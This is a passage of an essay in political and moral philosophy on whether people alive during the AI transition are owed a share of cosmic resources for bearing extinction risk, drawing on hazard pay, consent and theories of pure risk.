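# Are people who live through the AI transition owed a share of the cosmos for bearing its risk?

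## The argument and the facts it starts from

The risk-bearing argument holds that if very advanced AI turns out to be safe, the people who lived through its development should receive a large share of the resources it makes available, as compensation for the risk they bore. It starts from the observation that a small number of companies and governments are building systems that could kill everyone alive, and that most people never agreed to run that risk. If the systems are safe, they may give people access to far more resources than Earth has, including those of other stars and galaxies.

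Philosophers and courts have long asked whether someone who endangers others owes them anything when no harm follows, and whether a person who gambles with another's property must share the winnings. The AI transition raises both questions on an unusual scale. It endangers everyone at once, and the possible gains are so large that ordinary ideas about fair compensation give little guidance on how to divide them.

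### The AI transition and the risk of extinction

The AI transition is the period in which people develop and deploy AI far more capable than humans. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) described how it might go, as an assumption to reason from, without trying to show that it was likely. In their scenario, cheap machines come to replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Because these machines can also do AI research, early systems may quickly build better ones, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. Economic growth then speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude.

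The assumption now looks less remote. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and say that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone. Their admission matters to the argument because knowingly endangering others is morally different from doing so by accident.

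Extinction risk here means the chance that the transition kills every human. Bostrom and colleagues describe several routes to disaster. An AI system might not behave as its makers intended. It might help someone discover a weapon that is cheap, easy to build and capable of destroying humanity. Developers racing to be first might cut back on safety work, which would make the other failures more likely. Survey questions usually combine extinction with a permanent loss of human control over the future, so the resulting figures are an imperfect guide to anyone's chance of dying.

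Those figures vary widely. In a 2023 survey, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Three of the question's four versions drew medians of about 5% and the other drew 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a different event, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put its chance by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and at 2% if it progresses slowly. Some people in the field give much higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collected estimates of the chance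 of extinction from Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic (more than 10% within a decade), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI (about 50%, with no date), and Marcus Williams of OpenAI (70% within three years, absent regulation or a coordinated slowdown). In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. None of these numbers is based on a record of past cases. The argument doesn't need an exact number, because with 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths.

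### Cosmic resources

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. Bostrom and colleagues put them at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars. This estimate depends on a mature civilisation being able to build self-replicating probes, which would travel between galaxies at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light, set up an industrial base on a distant body and launch more probes from there. It also depends on there being no other intelligent civilisations in the observable universe, since they might already have taken many of the stars.

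An equal division among 8.2 billion people gives each person about a hundred million to ten billion stars. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion, so each share is roughly a thousandth to a tenth of a galaxy. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposed that an average star could sustain about ten billion biological humans. If so, even the smaller share could sustain 10¹⁸ people at a time, more than a hundred million times the present world population.

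What a living person could do with a share of the cosmos may depend on how long that person lives. Most stars are so distant that using them would take an immense time. If everyone now alive dies at the usual age, a title to part of a galaxy is worth only what somebody will pay for it today, or the satisfaction of leaving it to descendants. But Bostrom argued that it would be unwise to put the chance of some living people surviving to enjoy these resources below about 1%, because advanced technology might halt ageing. In the later paper, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn go further and treat lifespans free of biological ageing as a plausible consequence of superintelligence, arriving not long after it.

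The number of stars in an equal share is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, but how much they would benefit such a long-lived person is far more uncertain. Today, the benefit of extra wealth falls quickly once basic needs are met. Bostrom's example was that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off in well-being than many people with much less money. Future technology might weaken that pattern by turning resources into longer life and greater mental powers.

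### The girl in Azerbaijan

Bostrom and colleagues give the first full statement of the argument in their paper, first drafted in 2016. The argument is cautious partly because they ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should shift the priorities of people who already hold different moral and political views, rather than defending a moral theory. They call the result a "vector field" because it gives a direction of change from each starting view. One of the special circumstances is what they call risk externalities, the dangers that an activity creates for people who have no part in it.

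The argument's example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but will still bear her share of the risk from superintelligence. On this argument, fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. Anyone who gives weight to fairness should therefore want AI development to provide a "reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing" to everybody it endangers, including at least every human alive when the dangerous transition occurs. So far, the argument gives no reason to agree if one puts no weight on fairness.

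From this case they draw a general rule, the Risk Compensation Principle, which says that policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activities. The payment is for "probabilistic harm", meaning the chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. The principle is strongest where compensation after the event would fail, because the victim is dead or the person responsible lacks the money or insurance to pay.

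Extinction is the extreme case. It would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so any compensation that waits for the outcome can reach people only if the catastrophe does not happen. The principle therefore applies clearly to AI, but with the strange result that only people who were not harmed can ever collect.

The authors warn in a footnote that making innovators bear the cost of the risks they create for strangers, while ignoring the benefits, could produce worse incentives than ignoring both. Many useful activities, including scientific experiments, create both. A laboratory that had to pay all its neighbours for the small danger of its work, but could collect nothing from the distant patients its discoveries later cured, would do too little research.

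This falls well short of a claim to a large part of the universe. "Commensurate" is the most demanding word in the passage, since it ties the size of the payment to the size of the risk, but the authors give no rate for converting one into the other. Their recommendations require only that everyone get "some share of the benefit". They also imagine a world economy 50 to 75 times larger than that of 2017, in which 5% of output would give every human being an income of $40,000 a year, plus futuristic healthcare and other goods. They use this example to show how little generosity would cost a very rich world, not to set a payment for the risk. Still, a reader could accept all their reasoning about the girl and think that such an income settles her claim. Even giving every living person a whole star would use less than a hundred-millionth of the lower estimate of cosmic resources.

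### The stronger argument in six premises

It takes several more steps to get from a reasonable share for the girl to a large share of the cosmos for everyone now alive. The full risk-bearing argument has six premises.

1. The people who build superintelligent AI impose a risk of extinction on everyone alive, most of whom have not consented to it.
2. Exposure to such a risk calls for compensation, even if the harm never comes.
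3. The amount due is large on a cosmic scale.
4. The benefits that success would bring anyway do not already pay it.
5. Someone who is able to pay this amount owes it.
6. The claim belongs especially to people alive at the transition.

If all six hold and the transition goes well, the people who lived through it have a claim to a large share of cosmic resources.

Few people would dispute the first premise outright. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported an everyday version of it in September 2026, when an employee leaving Anthropic accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered American adults four views on the pace of AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The poll covers only one country,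 and wanting AI development paused or slowed is not quite the same as refusing consent to it. But no institution has asked the world's population for consent, and it is hard to say what procedure could obtain it.

The second premise concerns what philosophers call pure risk, which is exposure to a chance of harm when the harm never happens. A driver who speeds past a pedestrian and misses has clearly done something wrong, but it is much less clear whether the driver also owes the pedestrian money. If the driver owes no money, and nothing about extinction changes that conclusion, the argument fails.

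The third premise goes beyond the example of the Azerbaijani girl. The argument now needs a rule for converting a risk of death into an amount of resources, and the possible rules give vastly different amounts. A rule based on the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs gives a sum of money, while one that treats each endangered life as a stake in a gamble gives a fraction of the winnings, however large they are. The second rule puts the discussion on the scale at which some writers already propose to divide up galaxies.

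Even if a large debt does arise, a successful transition may already have settled it. A transition that goes well could cure diseases and extend lives by centuries, and in 2026 Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. A patient who comes through such an operation in good health does not usually think the surgeon owes them anything. The fourth premise is that people who survive the transition are in a different position from this patient. Whether they are depends largely on the baseline, the situation with which we compare their actual lives.

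The argument also needs someone who owes the share. No company owns anything comparable to a galaxy before the transition, so it could provide such a share only from the transition's gains. The people or institutions that end up holding those gains may not be the ones that created the danger, so the fifth premise has to connect the two. The sixth premise concerns who else could claim a share. If earlier generations, who lived under the threat of nuclear war, or later ones, who may face dangers of their own, could make the same claim with equal right, the argument might remain sound in substance while each claimant's share shrank towards nothing.

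Bostrom and colleagues' modest version needs much less than this. It relies on the second premise, a softened form of the first, and a weak form of the fifth, that policymakers can arrange for some of the benefits to reach the girl. Its principle covers anyone put at risk by another's activities and promises something to everybody the transition endangers, so an engineer who gladly joined an AI company would qualify along with the girl. Her lack of consent makes the unfairness easier to see, but the rule as stated doesn't require it. The modest version doesn't need the third premise. It doesn't need the fourth either, because it uses the benefits of success to compensate people and requires only that enough of them reach her. Nor does it single out one generation, as the sixth premise does. It includes "at least" the people alive at the time, and the paper's recommendations add anyone else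 whom the transition could harm. Objections to the third, fourth and sixth premises therefore don't defeat the girl's claim.

### Other grounds for sharing the benefits of AI

Many people who want the gains from AI to reach everyone have reasons unrelated to danger. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) give five such reasons for their Central Claim, that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies.

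Gabriel and Kasirzadeh first argue that people have human rights to adequate nutrition, health, shelter and education, and so have a claim to any technology that is necessary for securing these or is the best feasible means of doing so. That claim ends once their rights are met. The second argument, from beneficence, has no such limit. It holds that people ought to do something extraordinarily good if they can do it with little sacrifice, and that the developers of a powerful technology are often in that position. Critics can reply that advanced AI is extremely expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the expense should be judged relative to the gains, which are vast for a technology of this kind.

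The third argument is about luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a high-income country, and no child has done anything to cause this. If such inequality is unfair, luckier people have a responsibility to reduce it, and access to technology is one of the most powerful ways they can do so.

In the fourth argument, the global tree of knowledge, the claim is based on contribution. AI developers draw on ideas that many generations built up, and taking part in that practice carries a duty to give something back to it. They also depend on people working today, from miners and teachers to the taxpayers who fund research, and these people should get a fair return. The fifth argument concerns the world economy as a whole. Its rules bind people who never chose them, rest on coercion and shape lives everywhere, so principles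 of justice apply to it. On almost any account of those principles, the economy falls far short. Those who profit from it or have the power to improve it, including AI developers, share the duty to improve it.

None of the five arguments relies on danger as a reason for payment. If engineers could build superintelligence with no risk, all five would be as strong as before, but the risk-bearing argument would no longer apply. Conversely, a rich person in a perfectly just world who had contributed nothing to the making of AI could not appeal to unmet needs, bad luck, a fair return or economic injustice, but would face the same risk of extinction as the girl in Azerbaijan. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh name the imposition of risk as one of several further grounds for the Central Claim, alongside historical injustice and the common ownership of the Earth, but do not develop it.

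The reason for giving people a share affects who gets what. Arguments from need and luck favour the people who are worst off, and an argument from contribution favours those who contributed most. A claim based on risk depends on exposure, which is nearly uniform across the world's population, although the young have more years to lose than the old. None of the five arguments gives general priority to people alive at the transition. Need, luck and beneficence apply equally to people born a century later. The tree of knowledge argument gives credit to the dead as well as the living, and only the part about today's miners, teachers and taxpayers comes close to singling out the present generation. A person could accept all five arguments, want the benefits of AI to reach everyone, and still see no reason to reserve a large part of the cosmos for the people who happen to be alive now.

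## Hazard pay and the missing consent

Hazard pay is extra pay that a worker and an employer agree on in advance, in return for the worker accepting a danger that he or she could have refused. Money that arrives afterwards without an earlier promise is not hazard pay, and neither is money paid to someone who had no choice. If most people alive at the AI transition never agreed to its risks, nothing they receive for bearing them can be hazard pay. The comparison is still useful because an agreement settles several questions, including how much to pay, that someone has to answer another way without one.

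### What an agreed price settles

Adam Smith gave the classic account of why dangerous work pays more in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He observed that a blacksmith, though a skilled craftsman, seldom earned as much in twelve hours as a coal miner earned in eight. The blacksmith's work was less dirty and less dangerous, and he did it above ground in daylight. Coal miners at Newcastle commonly earned about double the wages of ordinary labourers, and in many parts of Scotland about three times as much. Smith thought wages made up for hardship, dirt and disgrace as well as danger. If a trade paid more than enough to make up for these drawbacks, other workers would join it and bring the wage down. Economists now call this extra pay a compensating wage differential.

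Suppose a mine needs 1,000 workers, and safe but otherwise identical jobs are available nearby. Some people would accept the danger for an extra $200 a year, some would want $5,000, and some would refuse at any price. The mine raises its offer until 1,000 people accept, say at an extra $1,000. This is just enough for the last person who accepts and more than enough for those who would have taken $200. People who wanted more than $1,000 keep their safe jobs. Nobody has to work out what the danger is worth. Each worker's acceptance is evidence that the premium was enough for that worker, who then has little reason to demand more later. Economists also use such premiums to estimate the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of dying.

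A Massachusetts court took this reasoning very far in *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842). It held that anyone who takes a job accepts its ordinary dangers, including the carelessness of fellow workers, and that "in legal presumption, the compensation is adjusted accordingly". Because the court presumed this, the railway did not have to show that Farwell's wage included extra pay for the danger.

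A market can set hazard pay for miners because they can turn the job down. Nobody can turn down the risk of the AI transition, so the price each person would accept for bearing it has never been observed. A payment of $1,000 would be more than some people would require and less than others would. A single payment large enough for everyone would have to satisfy the most reluctant person, who might refuse any amount. The people exposed may still have a claim, but the figure has to come from a court, a legislature or a moral theory.

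An agreed price can also be a bad one. Smith thought that most people underestimate their chance of loss, especially when they are young. Soldiers earned less than common labourers, yet young men enlisted eagerly at the start of a war, hoping for honours they had almost no chance of winning. "These romantic hopes make the whole price of their blood," he wrote. He also expected wages to balance the drawbacks of a job only in trades that were well known and long established. The AI transition is neither, and expert estimates of its danger vary manyfold. Even if people could have sold their acceptance of extinction risk, the price would have been a poor measure of what the risk was worth.

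Smith's own example also shows that high pay for dangerous work doesn't prove that the worker consented to the danger, because many Scottish colliers could not leave. According to AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Slavery* (2019), an act of 1606 made it illegal to hire a collier who had no testimonial from his current employer, so an employer who refused to write one could keep a man for life. Smith told his students that free workers were put off because anyone who worked in a pit for a year and a day became bound as well. Part of the triple wage in Scotland may therefore have been compensation for giving up one's freedom, and a collier whose master had bound him as a child had never agreed to give his up.

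### The miner, the conscript and the bystander

The clearest case of hazard pay is a miner who knows the danger, has other work available and accepts the wage. By contrast, the state orders a conscript to serve and also sets his pay. One way to measure his loss is to treat conscription as a tax equal to the difference between his actual pay and the pay that would have persuaded him to enlist. A later pension, bonus or land grant then looks like a partial refund, though the state decides the size of that too.

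Land grants are the nearest historical parallel to paying people with a share of the cosmos. From 1775 to 1855 the United States issued warrants for public land in return for military service, mainly to attract volunteers but also to reward veterans, according to the National Archives' *Bounty-Land Warrants for Military Service, 1775–1855*. The same 160 acres could be hazard pay for a recruit who had been promised them and a reward for a veteran who had served without that promise. Oberly's *Military Bounty Land Warrants in the United States, 1847-1900* reports that four acts passed between 1847 and 1855 granted 60 million acres, and that about one American family in nine received a warrant. Most families sold theirs for cash. Under the last of these acts, fourteen days of service could be enough to qualify, so the size of the grant had little to do with how much danger a soldier had faced.

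President Calvin Coolidge argued against paying soldiers afterwards in his *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval a Bill* (1924), which vetoed a bonus for First World War veterans, many of them draftees. He accepted a "sacred obligation" to the disabled and to the families of the dead, but held that the country owed able-bodied veterans nothing more, because serving the nation is a citizen's first duty and nobody should expect a fee for it. He added that the government had offered soldiers insurance in 1917 on the understanding that it would owe them nothing further. Congress overrode the veto. The rates were $1 for each day of service at home and $1.25 for each day overseas, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The extra 25 cents, the closest the law came to paying for danger, was the same for volunteers and draftees, and for men in the trenches and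 clerks in French ports.

Coolidge's main argument doesn't apply to AI because it depends on a duty to serve, and nobody has a duty to let a company or a foreign government put their life at risk. Someone could agree with the whole veto and still think the girl in Azerbaijan has a claim.

She is more like the people who lived downwind of American nuclear tests. The United States exploded 100 nuclear weapons at or above ground level in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and the fallout drifted over towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. In the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (1990), Congress recognised that these people and the miners who dug uranium for the weapons had been "involuntarily subjected to increased risk of injury and disease" for the sake of national security. It apologised and offered "partial restitution" of $50,000 to each downwind resident and $100,000 to each miner. Only people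 who had developed one of the listed diseases could claim, so the act is a precedent for paying people who were put at risk without being asked, but only if they were harmed.

The act also helps clarify what counts as consent. Congress included the uranium miners among those exposed involuntarily, even though they had taken their jobs for a wage. They had agreed to work underground, which is different from agreeing to breathe radioactive gas that few of them had been warned about. Nor did Congress treat the downwind residents as having consented, although they could vote for the government that ran the tests and the tests were meant to protect them as much as anyone.

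Most people alive at the AI transition are in the same position as those residents. Nobody has asked for their consent, they perform no service, and they have no duty to accept the danger, although they may share in whatever good comes of it. In one way they have even less choice, since a family in Utah that learned of the fallout could have moved, while nobody can move away from a risk of human extinction. Americans are perhaps a little closer to conscripts than other people. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down for fear that China will gain an advantage. That is a national-security reason, like the one for the nuclear tests, but it gives people in other countries no duty to bear the risk.

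### Agreement by choice and by conduct

The first premise of the risk-bearing argument is that most people have not consented to the risk. The most plausible exceptions are those who build AI or invest in it, since they generally know about the danger and nobody forced them to take part.

Even employees of AI companies, unlike miners, cannot escape the danger by quitting, because they would face almost exactly the same risk of extinction in any other job. Employers therefore have no need to pay extra for that risk. AI companies pay high salaries because the necessary skills are scarce, so strictly speaking, their employees have not received hazard pay for the risk of extinction either.

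Their claim is also weaker because they knowingly help to create the danger and usually gain from doing so. This gives them less to complain about than a stranger has, though how much less depends on the person. An investor who buys shares in the hope of enormous profits has chosen the gamble about as clearly as anyone can. An engineer who would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and who joined a company to make its systems safer, has not obviously chosen it. An enthusiast with no connection to the industry may contribute nothing to the danger and still gladly accept the risk. That acceptance is real, but it covers only the enthusiast's own life, not the neighbours' lives.

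Tacit consent is agreement that people show by what they do. Someone who orders a meal in a restaurant agrees to pay for it without saying so. One might argue that people who use AI products accept the development of AI in the same way.

This could not apply to everyone, because many people don't use the products. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of American adults did not use AI chatbots in February 2026. But use is spreading quickly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who said they never used AI for personal activities in their everyday lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Within a few years, nearly every adult in rich countries may use AI.

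Even then, using a chatbot to write a letter would not amount to accepting a risk of extinction. People who order a meal know they will have to pay for it, but people who ask for help with a letter may never have heard of superintelligence. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it, which suggests that use doesn't show approval. Giving up the products would not make anyone safer either. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He argued that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Paying customers are slightly more involved than the girl in Azerbaijan because they help fund more powerful systems, but each of them contributes a tiny amount.

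### Agreement that people would have given

It is harder to justify the risks of the AI transition by saying that people would have agreed if asked than it is to justify emergency surgery that way. Doctors rely on this hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient, because the patient cannot answer and the operation is for the patient's own good. Most adults alive today can answer, and they would disagree about whether the expected benefits of the transition outweigh its dangers to them. Someone dying of cancer might accept a large risk for faster medical research, while a healthy parent of small children might refuse a much smaller one.

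What people would have agreed to also depends on the terms. If most of them would have accepted the risk only in return for a guaranteed share of the gains, their hypothetical consent can't be a reason to refuse them that share. Hypothetical consent could excuse AI developers from paying only if people would have accepted the risk for nothing, or for benefits they were going to get anyway.

### Agreement by vote

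In a democracy, a majority can impose some risks on people who voted against them. A town that votes to build an airport exposes residents who voted no to a small danger of plane crashes, and most people think it has the right to. But no country has voted on whether to build superintelligence. At most, voters have elected governments that allow it. Liberty Fund's *Lectures on Justice, Police, Revenue and Arms* records Adam Smith calling the similarly indirect consent that Britons of his time gave through Parliament "very figurative", especially in Scotland, where very few people could vote. Far more people can vote today, but an election decided by prices and immigration still reveals little about what voters think of superintelligence.

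Some people have explicitly refused consent. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that its signatories ranged from Hinton, a pioneer of AI, to Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatures. The signatories object to the risk on present terms, and their call for public buy-in is close to a demand for democratic consent. But they are a self-selected group of fewer than two in every 100,000 people alive, so the statement can't show what everyone else thinks.

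Opinion polls are better evidence of that, at least for the United States. In a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% thought AI in the country was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found much the same in February, with 63% saying "too quickly", 2% "too slowly" and 16% not sure. It is hard to see how people who have not made up their minds could have consented. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally.

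None of these questions was about extinction. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota about the September poll, and he was worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Others may be happy with the pace because they think the risk of extinction is zero, so they have not knowingly accepted it either. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a more relevant poll in the same month as its statement. Just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. When asked who should decide whether to develop such systems, they ranked AI companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its results deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the other polls. Together the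 polls make it very hard to argue that the American public has agreed to what AI companies are doing.

Suppose, though, that opinion changed and a large majority of Americans voted to go ahead. Their vote might bind the Americans who lost, but Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, and they could not bind anyone in Azerbaijan, any more than a town can vote to send its sewage down the river to the next one. People in some countries, including China and Indonesia, have generally been more favourable to AI than Americans are. It is far from clear that their enthusiasm extends to superintelligence and its dangers, but even if it did, a Chinese majority could not accept the risk on behalf of an American. Only a decision by the whole world could bind everybody, and no institution exists that could make one.

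Children, who are more than a quarter of the world's population, can't consent in any of these ways. Parents can accept some risks for them, such as surgery, but mainly when the child stands to benefit. They can't sell the child's safety for their own gain. Scottish coal masters once claimed the right to bind a collier's children to the mine in exchange for a token gift, as AdamSmithWorks describes, but few people would now think that such a gift could bind anyone. So even if an AI engineer has given up any claim to compensation, the engineer's baby daughter still has as good a claim as the girl in Azerbaijan.

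### Unequal consent and equal payment

The first premise therefore still holds, because it requires only that most people have not consented. But the degree of consent varies widely. Founders and major investors are at one end, since they chose the gamble and expect to profit from it. Ordinary employees, enthusiasts and paying customers fall in between. Children, people who have never heard of the danger and people who have openly objected to it are at the other end.

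If people are owed a share of the cosmos because they never agreed to bear the risk, those who volunteered should get less than those who did not, or nothing. Giving every living person the same share needs some further reason.

One possible reason is that after a successful transition everyone would have an incentive to say they had opposed it, and nobody could check billions of such claims. The American radiation compensation programme avoids this problem by not requiring claimants to prove that they would have refused the risk. Since Congress amended the law in 2025, soldiers and others who took part in nuclear tests, downwind residents and uranium workers have all qualified for the same $100,000 if they develop a listed disease, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). The difficulty of checking is a good reason not to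 question AI enthusiasts and customers about their opinions, but a much weaker reason to pay the founders and largest investors of AI companies, whose part in creating the risk is a matter of public record.

The claim could instead rest on exposure alone, as it does in Bostrom and colleagues' Risk Compensation Principle, so that an engineer and a child could receive the same payment. But the argument would then lose the complaint that gave it much of its appeal, that a few people gambled with everyone's lives without asking. Its defenders would have to show that exposure to danger is itself a reason for payment, even for people who welcomed the danger and came to no harm.

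## Whether a danger that passes without harm calls for compensation

Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, uses the following case to separate pure risk from the harms that usually come with it. A woman is asleep when her housemate walks in, points a revolver at her and plays Russian roulette. No bullet fires, the housemate never does it again, and the woman never finds out. If she had found out, she might have become afraid, bought a lock or moved out, and each of these would have been a real harm. As it is, she bore only a chance of dying (one in six, if the revolver had six chambers and one bullet).

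People who live through a successful AI transition will have been in a similar position, although many of them will have known about the danger. If the housemate owes the sleeper nothing, it is hard to see why anyone would owe the survivors something just for having endangered them.

The housemate might owe a payment for a loss, but only if the sleeper lost something. The payment would put the sleeper where she would have been if nobody had come into her room. Redress for a wrong doesn't require a loss. Someone who walks across a field without permission violates the owner's rights even if the grass is undamaged, and a court can make the trespasser pay. The housemate might also owe the sleeper the truth and an apology, though the confession would probably be the first thing that really harmed her.

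### Risk as a loss

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that anyone who imposes such a risk damages this interest and makes them worse off. The victim doesn't have to be injured or even know about the risk. On this view, the sleeper lost something, and the housemate could owe the sleeper money for the risk just as she would for a broken lamp.

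Bowen objects that people don't usually want to avoid risk for its own sake. If someone wants snow only so they can ski, and then stays home, the snow does them no good. Similarly, the sleeper wants not to be at risk because she wants not to be shot, and she was not shot. A few people may dislike risk in itself, but the housemate would then have harmed the sleeper only if she were one of them. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends an account based on people's desires, while acknowledging that it is widely unpopular.

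Treating risk as a harm can also lead to double counting. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and a chance of the shock does harm in proportion to its probability. One person faces a 50% chance and another a 25% chance, and both get the shock. The first has then suffered 150 units of harm and the second 125, although both got the same shock. Finkelstein answers that the harm of the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so each has suffered 100. Bowen replies that the shock itself then made the first person worse off by only 50 and the second by 75. Finkelstein could perhaps accept this, since the risk had already done part of the harm. She would still have to explain why the harm of being at risk lasts only if the risked harm doesn't occur.

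The legal philosopher Stephen Perry offers a simpler explanation of why the sleeper seems to have lost something. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), he distinguishes core interests, such as life and health, from secondary interests that matter because they protect the core ones. We have a secondary interest in other people not endangering us. If someone damages that interest but leaves our core interests intact, Perry's intuition is that we have not been harmed.

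John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) that a risk can take away something more basic, people's autonomy, by leaving them with fewer safe options. If someone sets a trap on a path, you can no longer walk there safely, even if you never meant to go that way. Oberdiek accepts that only some risks have this effect, since a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who lives and works in a city.

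Extinction risk does not fit this account well. It arguably takes away all of a person's safe options, since it makes every option equally unsafe, but people can still choose among jobs, homes and partners as they did before. The account also has trouble with people who cannot make choices. Bowen points out that babies have no autonomy to lose, yet playing Russian roulette on a baby is plainly serious. A theory of what AI developers owe should not exclude infants, since they are among those who most clearly never consented.

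*When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) raises a similar objection about a person in a coma and suggests that the real injury is to dignity. Someone who tries to shoot you treats your life as if it didn't matter, and this damages your standing as an equal even if the bullet misses. Placani limits the argument to people who impose a risk because they want to cause harm. She contrasts them with the organiser of a drag race who puts obstacles on the track to make it more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. AI developers are much more like the organiser. Placani allows that reckless or negligent risks can also injure dignity, but does not work out which.

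In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe (2021) doubts that a probability can harm anybody. In one example, Beth fires a revolver at Adam, thinking it holds one bullet when it holds a blank. The one-in-six risk exists only in Beth's mind, so it can't affect Adam's interests. Rowe then considers a risk that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. A machine tumbles twenty lottery balls and will shoot Adam if it draws number 13. If Adam had a guardian who knew that another ball would come up, the guardian would pay nothing to remove the risk, yet removing it should be worth something if the risk itself were harming Adam.

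A possible answer is to define probability differently, as Stefánsson (2024) does in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, where it is the best judgement anyone could make with all the relevant facts. Risk defined this way is a feature of the world, like the temperature, and can make Adam less safe whether or not he knows about it. If someone really could predict the draw perfectly, the probability of number 13 was zero and Adam was never at risk.

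This is a reasonable defence of the idea that risk can be a harm, but it may not help the survivors of the AI transition. A perfectly informed observer might be able to tell beforehand, from an AI system's design, whether it would kill everyone. If the system turns out to be safe, Stefánsson's kind of probability may have been close to zero all along. The 5% or 10% that experts give today would then have reflected the experts' ignorance, and survivors could not show that they had ever faced a risk of the harmful kind.

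So it is hard to argue that the survivors have lost something merely by having been at risk. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* concludes that risk can itself be harmful, but only in a narrow range of cases. This doesn't make the housemate's behaviour acceptable. Bowen, Perry and Rowe all allow that imposing a risk can wrong someone without harming them, which gives the second premise another possible basis.

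### Wrongs that cause no loss

Perry's example of a harmless wrong is a broken promise. Someone promises to turn a pirouette at a certain time but doesn't, and the person they promised never finds out. That person had a right to the pirouette, but their life has gone no worse without it. People can likewise have a right that others not endanger them, because such a right helps to protect their lives. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, hold that pure risk can be wrong even in a world where every outcome is settled in advance, so we don't have to resolve the debate about probability before calling it wrong.

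It is less clear that such a wrong calls for compensation. In 1880 the British judge Lord Blackburn stated the usual rule for damages, which is to put the injured person in the position they would have been in without the wrong. The sleeper is already in that position. Perry regards this rule as only a first approximation. For example, if two people wrongfully start fires that join and burn down a house, a court may make either of them pay, even though the other fire would have destroyed the house anyway. But the owner of the house, unlike the sleeper, has suffered a loss.

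Courts sometimes award large sums for wrongs that cause no loss. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a company dragged a mobile home across an elderly couple's snowy field after they repeatedly refused permission. The jury awarded them $1 because the field was undamaged, and another $100,000 to punish the company. Wisconsin's highest court upheld both awards. Sebok (2013) notes in *Are Risks Wrong?* that punitive payments like the $100,000 need a justification, and that deterrence is the easy one to give. A sum chosen for deterrence depends on what will discourage the wrongdoer, so it is little guide to what the victim deserves.

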